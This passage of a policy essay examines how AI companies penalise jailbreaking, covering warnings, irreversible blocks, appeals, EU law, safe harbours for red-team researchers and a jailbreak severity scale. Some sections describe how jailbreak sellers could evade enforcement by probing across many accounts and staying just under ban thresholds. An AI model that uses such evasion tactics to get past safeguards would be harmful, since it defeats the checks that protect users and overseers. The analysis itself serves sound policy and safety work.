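When OpenAI has high confidence that a user broke its policy, it blocks that user's identifier completely. In June 2026 its developer guide added that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and the sentence was still there on 23 November. OpenAI currently uses these restrictions for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A swift block is easy to defend in those fields because a single correct answer could matter a great deal, but an irreversible one is harder to justify when no classifier is right every time.

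The procedure is thus more lenient with organisations than with their users. An organisation gets an email and usually a week to act, while a user can be blocked straight away, and OpenAI cannot lift the block. Organisations can receive warning and deactivation notices about an identifier from OpenAI, but a user learns of them only if the organisation passes them on. OpenAI also expects organisations to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. Organisations therefore have good reason to police their users and little reason to give another chance to a user they have doubts about.

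### Two other ladders

OpenAI has a separate procedure for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges the company is still tuning its monitoring, which may sometimes flag legitimate security work. The differences from the GPT-5 procedure mostly favour the person under suspicion.

| | GPT-5 procedure | Cybersecurity procedure |
|---|---|---|
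| Role of the seven days | Usual deadline before an organisation loses access | Length of the loss of access |
| Before an individual loses access | High confidence in a violation | Human review and warnings |
| Return of an individual's access | OpenAI cannot unblock the identifier | Access is lost only temporarily, and support can be asked to restore it sooner |

An organisation that sends no identifiers gets less protection under the cybersecurity procedure, because OpenAI may suspend all of its users at once. OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less of a record to judge their conduct over time.

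Anthropic's system is looser, because the company reserves the right to warn, throttle (slow down), limit, suspend or terminate a customer's access but does not promise to take those steps in order. Anthropic says on its support pages that it warns users whose prompts it believes violate its policy. Warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business can receive one because of a few of its users. Anthropic lists repeated violations as a ground for a ban, which suggests that a single violation is often not enough.

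Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* also describes an unusual middle step. The company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the rules, and lift them after a period with few or no violations. Of these procedures, this is the closest to tit for tat, because the sanction ends when the conduct improves. Customers keep the service in the meantime, although more of their legitimate requests will probably fail.

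Anthropic leaves much of the work of policing the users of its customers' products to those customers. *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that customers have people review flagged prompts and restrict or remove users with high violation rates. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well any of this works. Anthropic reports its bans but publishes no matching count of warnings, so nobody else can tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts had a chance to change course.

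### The hobbyist and the seller on the ladder

The hobbyist who pasted in a jailbreak to finish a violent scene would face the lightest penalty first. The company could block the requests it catches and, after several evenings, send him a message that names the rule. If he carried on, stricter filters for a month would make the jailbreak less useful without stopping his other work. A suspension would come only after that. At each stage, he would still have something to lose by sharing or selling the jailbreak.

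A ban at the first offence would protect very little, since the scene he wanted harms nobody. It might also send him to an open-weight model, where no company could warn him. The best evidence on how he would respond to the warning comes from social platforms.

The seller would benefit if graded penalties counted offences separately for each account, because every new account would begin with a clean record. Suppose each account earned him $50 a day and the company gave him seven days' notice. He would earn $350 per account during the notice period, and would profit whenever a replacement account cost less than that.

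A company can avoid this by counting offences against the operation and by looking at more than the prompts. The seller may use the same jailbreak as the hobbyist, but his false names, resale of access and return after each closure set him apart. On that evidence the company could skip the warning, close every account it can link to him, and then consider a lawsuit.

### When a warning helps the attacker

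The main objection to graded penalties, which supporters of the strict view also raise about suppliers, is that a warning gives a determined attacker time and information. He may learn from it which conduct led to his detection. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need only one more useful answer, and a week is enough time to get it.

A warning delays only the action against the account. Filters still apply to each request during the seven days, and OpenAI's procedure is to return errors as well as send the email. These safeguards offer the least reassurance about the people who matter most, since an attacker with a working jailbreak is already getting past some of the filters.

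A better reply is that serious offenders can start with heavier penalties. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes Ayres and Braithwaite's model as always starting with the mildest response, and an AI company that followed this literally would have no good answer to the objection. Ostrom's principle is more flexible, because the sanction depends on how serious the offence is as well as whether it is repeated. OpenAI already skips steps when it has high confidence in a violation, and Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material whatever the customer's record.

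If a company can start with whatever penalty it likes, customers cannot predict the penalty for a first offence, and graded penalties no longer give them a reason to stop at a small offence. The company would have to publish the kinds of conduct that forfeit a warning. Its choice of criteria would decide some hard cases, because a rule that denied a warning to anyone who distributes a circumvention tool would catch both the doctoral student and the seller, while a rule about false identities and unauthorised resale would catch only the seller.

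## The case for clear rules, reasons and appeals

People who care most about fair procedure want an AI company to state its rules in advance, and a published list of the conduct it punishes without a warning would also meet that demand. When the company punishes a customer, they want it to tell him which rule he broke and how, let him answer, and have someone who took no part in the first decision review the case. Someone can hold this view and still favour banning tool builders at the first offence, because it doesn't settle how harsh the penalty should be.

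The argument starts from the company's power. Contract law usually lets a business turn away customers it dislikes. But an AI company decides disputes in which it is a party, and a freelance translator who loses her account may lose the tool her prices depend on. Critics can reply that she could subscribe to a rival the same day. That is a good answer for many individual subscribers, but a poor one for a business that has built its product on a single model. It would fail for everyone if companies began to share lists of banned customers.

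A hearing also gives the company facts that its logs lack, such as that the customer asking about overdoses is a nurse.

### The Santa Clara Principles

The best-known statement of these demands, *The Santa Clara Principles*, came out of disputes over social media. Human rights groups and academics drew up the principles in 2018, and fourteen organisations, including Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the current version in 2020 and 2021. Twelve large companies have endorsed them, including Apple, Google, Meta and Reddit. The principles cover account suspensions as well as post removals.

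A notice should identify the content at issue, name the specific clause the user broke, and explain how the company found the violation, for instance through automated detection or a complaint. The user should be able to read the notice even after losing the account. On appeal, a person or panel not involved in the first decision should consider any new information from the user and explain the result. Companies should prioritize appeals against the most severe penalties.

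The case for giving reasons is arguably stronger for AI services than for the platforms the coalition had in mind. Other people can read a public post and judge whether the platform was right to remove it, but nobody outside the company can check a ban for private prompts unless the customer knows what they are accused of.

The coalition allows a company to make exceptions to the duty of notice, such as for spam, phishing and malware, as long as the company's published rules set them out. An AI company could use the same exception to withhold detailed reasons from sellers of bypass tools, if it announced beforehand that it would.

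### Fair treatment and later conduct

Supporters also expect fair procedure to reduce misconduct. According to the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice, people judge how an authority treats them separately from whether they like its decision, and they follow rules more willingly when the treatment seems fair. They look for consistent rules, respect, a chance to give their side, and signs that the authority cares about their needs.

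Facebook allowed researchers to test this on people whose posts it had removed for breaking its rules. In the first of two studies, users who rated the procedure as fair were less likely to post violating content again. That could be because people who respect rules are also more likely to call enforcement fair, so in the second study the researchers sent randomly chosen users a message stressing the fairness of Facebook's procedures. These users were less likely to break the rules again than users who got no message.

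Random assignment makes the second result much more convincing. However, the experiment varied only what Facebook told people about its procedure. A company might get the same benefit by praising an unfair system, at least until its customers noticed the unfairness.

Some of the same researchers later surveyed rule-breakers on Twitter. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, matched 10,487 responses to Twitter's records of violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. People who felt fairly treated reoffended slightly less (a standardised coefficient of −0.05, where 0 means no association), and the whole statistical model accounted for only 3% of the variation in reoffending. Past violations predicted reoffending better than perceived fairness did. Only 5.6% of those who saw the invitation responded, and people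 whom Twitter had already removed did not see it.

The survey better supports stating the rule. Twitter had notified every respondent of a violation within the previous month, yet a quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or were unsure. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, while 1.6% admitted wanting to harm someone. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak after a refusal almost certainly knows he is getting around something, but he may well think of it as a game with the chatbot and not realise he could lose his account.

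### What European law guarantees

The European Union has turned parts of this view into law. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or store information for their users, and five of its articles are relevant to sanctions.

Article 14 requires all such companies to explain in their terms, in plain language, what restrictions they may impose and how they use algorithms and human reviewers to decide. They must also enforce the terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

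Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. According to the European Commission, its central duty is that whenever a host removes or restricts content, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons. The same applies when a host suspends or closes an account because of its content. The statement must cover the facts the host relied on, the law or contract term it applied, any use of automation, and the ways to contest the decision. It must be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow. The host does not have to send a statement if it lacks the user's contact details or if the content is deceptive commercial material sent in bulk.

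Article 20 covers only online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread their users' information to the public. A user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it entirely to software. The article doesn't require the complaint to be reviewed by someone other than the person who made the first decision, so it offers less than the Santa Clara coalition wanted.

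Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, but the body cannot force the platform to restore the account.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a system of graded penalties. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and only after a warning. Most jailbreaking involves no such content, and the article does not prevent a company from immediately closing an account for breaching its terms.

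Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets people refuse decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but it must then offer human intervention and let the person state their view and contest the result. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, and found that Uber's human reviewers had little more than a symbolic role. A ban that costs a freelancer her income might also qualify, but a hobbyist who loses a chatbot used for horror stories would find it harder to show a significant effect.

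### Which AI services the European rules cover

The DSA fits AI services awkwardly because its drafters had social networks and marketplaces in mind. A social network that lets a model reply in public, as X does with Grok, is plainly a platform. A gallery where customers publish the images they generate probably is too. A private conversation with a chatbot is not shared with the public, and lawyers can argue over whether the company is even hosting it as the Act defines hosting.

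Anthropic accepts that the EU Digital Services Act covers certain features of Claude.ai and publishes reports on them. The overview to its first report, the *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), covers May to December 2025 and does not name the features. It describes classifiers that screen for violations in real time, checks of uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material, the blocking of web addresses in search, and action against accounts. It gives no totals for sanctions or complaints, which belong in separate templates that the European Commission prescribes. Anthropic says the format does not always suit a service like Claude.

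Even complete totals would reveal little about jailbreakers, because the report omits every feature outside the Act. Anthropic has also calculated that, over the six months to October 2025, it had well under 45 million European users, the threshold at which the Act imposes further duties on very large platforms. The duties to give reasons and handle complaints also apply below that threshold, so the uncertainty for Claude's customers is which features the Act covers.

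The result is somewhat arbitrary. If the hobbyist lived in Lyon, his right to a statement of reasons could depend on whether he used the jailbreak in a private chat or in a feature that publishes his work. The seller might have no such right if the company banned him for using false names and for resale, because article 17 covers penalties for content.

### Appealing to OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside the scope of these laws, customers depend on what each company offers.

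| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against a ban | Link in the closure email, or a web form | Form that opens after logging in with the banned account |
| Appeal against a warning | Link in the warning email, or a web form | Email |
| Reasons | Customers should find them in the notice | The appeals page does not promise them |
| Deadline for a decision | None promised | None promised |
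| Reviewer separate from the first decision | Not promised | Not promised |

OpenAI asks customers who appeal a warning or closure to explain why they think it was a mistake. The more specific the notice was, the more useful this chance to respond is. Anthropic sends appeals to its Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems behind the bans. It may assign them to staff who had no part in the original decision, but it doesn't publicly commit to this. Anthropic lets banned customers export their data, with limits that depend on the violation, so a wrongly banned writer need not lose her drafts while she waits.

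The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard of what AI developers disclose, scored developers on whether they justified enforcement actions to users and whether they offered an appeal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rewrote the list of 100 items, which now includes the process and frequency of enforcement but has no item named for reasons or appeals. The average score fell from 58 to about 40, partly because the test had changed. Anthropic met the standard on every item where OpenAI did, except those on bug bounties and data retention, so it was at least as open as OpenAI about enforcement. The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well while running a poor appeals process.

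### The Oversight Board's first ban case

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case on a permanent account ban in 2026. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The account had nearly reached the number of strikes that leads to a ban. Meta banned it early because of the threats, and the Board agreed.

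The Board was much less satisfied with the procedure. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. One of its public pages listed five strikes as the point at which a user loses the ability to post for 30 days, and another listed ten. Instagram also had almost no penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but only by blocking it from broadcasting live, which was unrelated to the user's violations. The Board suggested a period in which such a user could read but not post.

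More than 750 people sent in comments, and many complained that they did not know why Meta had banned them or that it had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments illustrate what the experience is like, but not how common such bans are, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a participant described a similar experience of appealing on TikTok. Whether the platform restored the content or confirmed the violation, the user did not learn what the supposed offence had been.

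Meta's case suggests that giving users reasons may not stop them from breaking the rules. Meta presumably sent the user a message after each violation linking to the policy he had broken, but he carried on. The Board heard nothing from him because Meta had referred the case itself. Users still cannot appeal to the Board against account bans.

The Oversight Board drew principles from the case that it hopes other companies will follow. A company should publish which violations lead to an immediate ban, which count towards one, and the thresholds for each. It should let users argue their case in writing, and it should not use the same automated process to decide both the ban and the appeal. The Board stressed this for immediate bans, where a single classifier mistake is enough for a user to lose their account. OpenAI's block on an individual's safety identifier, which the company says it cannot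 lift, would not meet these principles, however good the reasons for the block.

### Why companies keep quiet

A tool builder could use the reasons for a ban, like warnings, to avoid detection, although supporters of giving reasons assume that people will use them to behave better. Suppose he opens ten accounts and tries a different version of his tool on each. If the company explains every ban, he learns which versions it detects and sells the others. An exact threshold also helps him, because if he knows that the fifth violation brings a ban, he can commit four. An appeal may get him a fuller explanation than the original notice. He can then pass this information on to thousands of customers, so explaining a single ban could weaken a safeguard for everyone. On this view, the company is right to be vague, and its innocent customers have to accept that.

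Withholding the reasons for a sanction hides less from a tool builder than it may seem to. When a classifier blocks a request, he learns within seconds that the attempt failed. He learns just as much from a ban that quickly follows the offence, which is why some game companies delay bans and issue them in groups. Vague notices mainly hide what he cannot find out by experiment, such as which of his accounts the company has connected and how.

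Most of the evidence on how people respond to explanations comes from Reddit, where moderators remove posts and sometimes say why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that explaining a removal lowered the odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, so a company with millions of users could automate them.

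This result may support giving reasons, but the study cannot distinguish obedience from evasion, because users who learn to hide their violations also have fewer posts removed. A much larger study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It covered 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and classed people as compliant if they neither stopped posting nor kept having posts removed, which would also describe a skilled evader. The researchers note that earlier work left this question open.

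*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, who followed about 10,000 Reddit users. They found that after a removal, users' posts broke fewer rules and received more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when moderators had given an explanation or guidelines. Upvotes are a useful measure because hiding a violation better would not obviously make a post more popular, so at least some of these users had probably learned what the community wanted.

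Reddit users who want readers can usually get them by following the rules. The hobbyist is in a similar position if the company tells him how he may ask for violent fiction, but following the rules would end the seller's business. Zhou and colleagues also found that longer explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. Only 33 of the 480 language effects they tested held up after statistical correction, so this is no more than a reason for caution.

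### Disclosing the rule without the detector

A company can explain what its rule forbids without explaining how it detects violations. It can withhold the patterns it searches for, the score at which a classifier raises a flag, and the technical traces that connect two accounts. Customers need to know the rule to follow it, and they need to know what they are accused of doing to answer the charge, but they seldom need to know how the company found out.

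The Santa Clara coalition asked companies to publish the key criteria that their automated systems use to make decisions. That may be reasonable for a filter that removes nudity, but publishing the criteria for detecting circumvention would give people who build circumvention tools much of the information they want.

Suppose the hobbyist has used his jailbreak on several evenings and the company decides to suspend him for a week. It could send him this:

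> Your account has been suspended for violating our policies. If you believe this is a mistake, contact support.

He might conclude that the company objects to horror stories. He cannot correct the mistake if it was one, and he does not know what to avoid next week. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a forum discussion of the 2019 Reddit study, one participant had the same complaint about telling people that their post was "inappropriate", since they will simply answer that it was fine. The company could write this instead:

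> We have suspended your account until 14 March. In early March, including on the evening of 4 March, you repeatedly sent instructions meant to make the model ignore its safety limits. Section 3 of our usage policy forbids this. Our automated systems flagged the messages and a member of staff confirmed the violation. You may write violent fiction and rephrase requests that the model declines. You can contest this decision by replying to this message with anything we should know, such as whether you had permission to test the model. Someone who was not involved in the suspension will answer within five days. You can still download your work.

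The second notice gives him the rule, the conduct, the role of automation and a way to appeal. It omits the phrases that triggered the flag and any score. It also mentions only one evening, because if he had used the jailbreak on eleven evenings and the notice listed three, he would know that the company had missed the other eight. A single clear example reveals less than a full list, but it also gives an innocent customer less to rebut, so the reviewer should look at the whole record even when the customer cannot.

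Some charges are harder to state without revealing how the company detected the violation. A company may ban someone because it thinks he is a person it banned in May, when the two only share a computer. Unless he knows that this is the accusation, he will waste his appeal defending his prompts. The company can tell him the charge and invite proof of who he is without revealing which trace connected the accounts. If it is investigating a seller, it could also delay the notice until it has found his other accounts, much as Microsoft kept its lawsuit under seal until it could seize the Storm-2139 website. Delay is easier to justify than permanent silence because the seller, or someone the company has mistaken for him, eventually learns the charge.

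Ban thresholds are the most difficult detail. If a company reports each strike and publishes the number that leads to a ban, customers know how many violations they have left. This is tolerable for occasional jailbreaking, because a customer who stops one strike short of a ban has still stopped. It would be reckless for requests about biological weapons, but there a company can announce that a single violation leads to a ban, which leaves customers no spare violations to exploit.

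### Can appeals fix a system this large?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objects on different grounds that would hold even if reasons taught evaders nothing. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argued that lawyers wrongly picture a platform as a court that rules on one post after another. Platforms make millions of decisions, most of them by machine, and the results depend on earlier choices about how to write the rules, where to set classifier thresholds and which mistakes to tolerate. An appeal can correct one outcome while leaving those choices in place. It may even protect them, because the company can point to its appeals process as proof that it is accountable. Douek preferred to regulate the system itself, for instance by requiring companies to publish moderation plans, report on how they carried them out, and separate the staff who enforce rules from those with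 commercial goals.

Appeals correct few wrongful bans if most of the people affected never appeal. In a hypothetical case, a company bans 10 million accounts, 1% of them (100,000) by mistake. If one in ten of the wrongly banned customers appeals and reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes, 8,000 people get their accounts back and 92,000 do not. Halving the error rate of the original decisions would spare 50,000 people, most of whom would never have appealed.

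Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that few experts held the view Douek was attacking. The more practical reply is that a company can offer appeals and run audits, and each makes the other work better. An audit that halves the error rate doesn't help the nurse who is still wrongly banned. Her appeal might also show the auditors where to look, since a cluster of successful appeals from hospital staff would point to a fault in one classifier. The company would also need to re-examine a random sample of bans, because the people who appeal are probably not typical of those it has wrongly banned.

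Scale is also less of an obstacle for account bans than for posts. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, a heavy load but far fewer than the messages its classifiers check. It could reserve the fullest review for customers who would lose the most, such as businesses and people with years of work in their accounts, although a free user with a good case would have reason to resent that.

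Neither appeals nor audits help a customer who broke a rule and thinks the rule is wrong. OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing. If it suspended the doctoral student for testing its models without permission, a new reviewer would have to uphold the suspension, even if OpenAI had sent her an exact notice and read her reply carefully.

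## The case for protecting good-faith researchers

Supporters of a safe harbour want to change the rule that the doctoral student broke. They argue that companies should protect people who test safeguards in good faith, because outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff miss or would rather not publicise.

Companies can't easily tell good-faith researchers from attackers. To learn whether a safeguard fails, a researcher has to send the requests it is meant to block, usually in many versions, and she may write a program to do so. If a request gets through, her log looks like an attacker's. She may then publish a method that other people misuse. She differs from an attacker mainly in what she does later, when she reports the flaw and doesn't use or sell the model's output, but the company may have closed her account by then.

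Anthropic considers penetration testing and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) potentially legitimate or harmful, depending on who does it and with whose permission. With Fable 5, it aims to block all such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

### Which researchers lost their accounts

The best-known proposal for protection is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), written by 23 researchers who had tested AI systems or studied the law around such tests. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, had done this most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders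 cannot tell how many there were or what they had sent. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

The one case it describes involved an artist who was investigating what he and a co-author called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company banned his payment cards and email addresses, which made it hard to return. Midjourney also added penalties to its terms, which warned customers that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". The dispute was about copyright, so it is weak evidence of how companies treat people who test safety filters, but it does show why a company is a poor judge of research that could get it sued.

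Longpre and colleagues also collected impressions from informal conversations among themselves and others in the field. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some chose milder topics than the ones they thought most important, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. The people in these conversations wanted the policy to change, so they may have overstated the problem, but the conversations also left out anyone the rules had scared away altogether.

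### A legal promise and a technical promise

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments, because a company that promises not to sue a researcher can still close her account.

Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to bring a DMCA claim against a researcher who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat her access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. If someone else sued her, it would make it known that she had acted in good faith. But a company cannot waive criminal law. In some countries, knowingly generating certain images is a crime, even as a test, and only a government can make an exception.

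Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It could not restrict research for being against its interests. It would offer an access programme with independent review of proposals, run a transparent appeals process, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised.

In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy covers and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone else's personal data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

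The paper compared the policies of seven companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but Anthropic's and Meta's covered only conventional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. Both companies also reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, although the scope remained unclear. Cohere had no formal safe harbour but allowed stress tests if the tester reported any harmful output. Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered nothing comparable. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a process for appealing penalties.

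Progress since then has been uneven. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside evaluation. Anthropic now has an appeals form, which it lacked in 2024. OpenAI's current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" fits poorly with the protection it offered academics in 2024, because researchers who can test only by invitation have little independence.

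### Routes open to researchers in 2026

A researcher can ask Anthropic for prior authorisation to jailbreak its models. Anthropic also runs a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a company that hosts schemes for reporting flaws. Security researchers can use it to submit potential jailbreaks related to cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements of the programme mentions a reward or specifies who counts as a security researcher, what they may publish, or whether their accounts are safe while they test.

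OpenAI chooses its testers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a network whose members apply, pass vetting and then wait for OpenAI to commission work, for some as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. OpenAI had a bug bounty by 2024, but that year Longpre and colleagues found that AI companies' safe harbours mostly covered conventional security problems and left out jailbreaks.

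The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that HackerOne (2026) launched in January, is the closest thing to an industry-wide promise. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research on its own systems, including attempts to bypass safeguards, as authorised. The company also agrees to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. HackerOne hosts testing programmes commercially, so it gains when more companies invite testing, but the statement's terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

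HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidelines say that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards, but no independent person settles the dispute. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop reported when the guidelines launched that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

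These routes differ on three points that matter to the doctoral student:

- **Who qualifies.** OpenAI's network admits the people OpenAI selects, and Anthropic decides whom to authorise. HackerOne's statement protects anyone whose research meets its definition of good faith, provided the company has adopted it.
- **What she may publish.** Anthropic's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities supports a researcher's right to go public but requires her to coordinate the timing with the company. The policy concerns flaws in information systems, so it may not cover a jailbreak. HackerOne's statement protects ethical disclosure without setting one waiting period for every company.
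- **What happens to her account.** Prior authorisation from Anthropic should protect it, because authorised jailbreaking does not break the rule. HackerOne's statement promises exemptions from the terms of service but does not mention suspensions. A researcher could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose access halfway through her project.

The third gap would be easy to close. A company could link each test to an account and have a person review the record before any automatic ban took effect. The filters could keep blocking individual requests in the meantime, since a safe harbour doesn't require a company to switch off its safeguards. Some companies go further and relax safeguards for customers they have vetted.

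### Rating a jailbreak's severity

A company that receives hundreds of reports also has to decide which are urgent. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others so that companies and governments can describe a jailbreak in the same terms.

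The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the technique on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 goes to a technique that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the useful parts.
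- **Breadth** is the number of different tasks or targets the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

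The provisional level is CJS-0 if the score g is 0. Otherwise it depends on the sum of the four scores, g + b + w + d. Anthropic can later raise the level, for instance if there is no quick fix or if the technique becomes worse when combined with another, but it cannot lower it.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores zero for capability gain.

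The scale rates techniques, and Anthropic did not write it to set penalties. But graded penalties need some measure of seriousness, which makes the scale tempting to use. Two invented cases show how well that would work.

In the mild case, a customer jailbreaks the model to get an explanation of a flaw that vendors fixed years ago. The jailbreak adds no capability, so it rates CJS-0 however easy or well known it is. Blocking the request or warning the customer seems enough, and the CJS scale helps keep the company from treating every successful jailbreak as an emergency.

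In the severe case, one technique reliably produces expert-level attacks on many kinds of target, works on the first attempt and is available on a public forum. It would get the highest score on all four axes and reach CJS-4. The company should fix the weakness immediately. But the score is not enough to decide what should happen to the person who found the technique, who may have reported it privately a week before somebody else posted it.

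Discoverability is the axis least suited to judging people. A seller who keeps his jailbreak secret to protect his income lowers its discoverability score, while a hobbyist who copies a famous jailbreak is using one with the highest score. If penalties followed the total score, this axis would favour the seller. The rule that a level can only go up makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be unfair in sentencing because it leaves no room for mitigating circumstances. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to assess cases involving violent fiction or sexual images.

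A company could use the scale for one part of the decision and the person's conduct for the other:

| | Reported promptly and not misused | Used without reporting | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild jailbreak | No penalty | Warning | Ban for unauthorised resale |
| Severe jailbreak | Urgent fix, account stays open | Immediate suspension, then review | Immediate ban and possible lawsuit |

For this purpose, the company should score the technique as it stood when the customer used it. Otherwise the offence could become more or less serious because a rival later released a better model.

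### What US copyright law allows

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201, the DMCA's anti-circumvention rule, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get around safeguards on AI models to study bias. HackerOne and other supporters wanted it to also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of AI safety research.

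The Register called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that she found the conduct the researchers described did not appear to fall under Section 1201. The companies' terms of service and their enforcement held the researchers back, and an exemption would not change either. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

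The refusal came with a clarification that helps researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three practices that the Office placed outside Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast customers can send requests. The article is partisan, since it celebrates a clarification requested by the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigned for legal protection. But it also says that researchers still have no exemption, that bypassing encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could still apply. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under that Act, but a study of bias or sexual imagery may not count as security research.

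The Office's reading also helps sellers. If a jailbreak prompt does not bypass an access control, a tool that only supplies such prompts probably does not violate the ban on trafficking in circumvention devices. That weakens Microsoft's argument in the Storm-2139 case that its content filters control access to copyrighted software, although a judge could disagree with the Office. The reading does not affect Microsoft's claims about stolen API keys.

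The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round and, on 28 October 2026, sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December to file evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The 2024 refusal left AI researchers with no exemption to renew, so they would need a new one. Even if they got it, a company could still close their accounts.

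### Judging conduct or credentials

Anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone selling a relay that gets around safety filters could call it a long-running experiment, and someone caught asking for attack code could say he was about to report the flaw. Companies therefore need a test for good faith, and the main choice is whether to judge people by what they do or by who they are.

Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbour judges conduct. It protects researchers who followed the rules and can justify their actions afterwards in court. They argue that this would not help malicious users, who would be as open to a lawsuit as before. A workable test of conduct could ask four things:

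- **Scope:** Did she test only the systems the policy covers, without touching other people's accounts or data?
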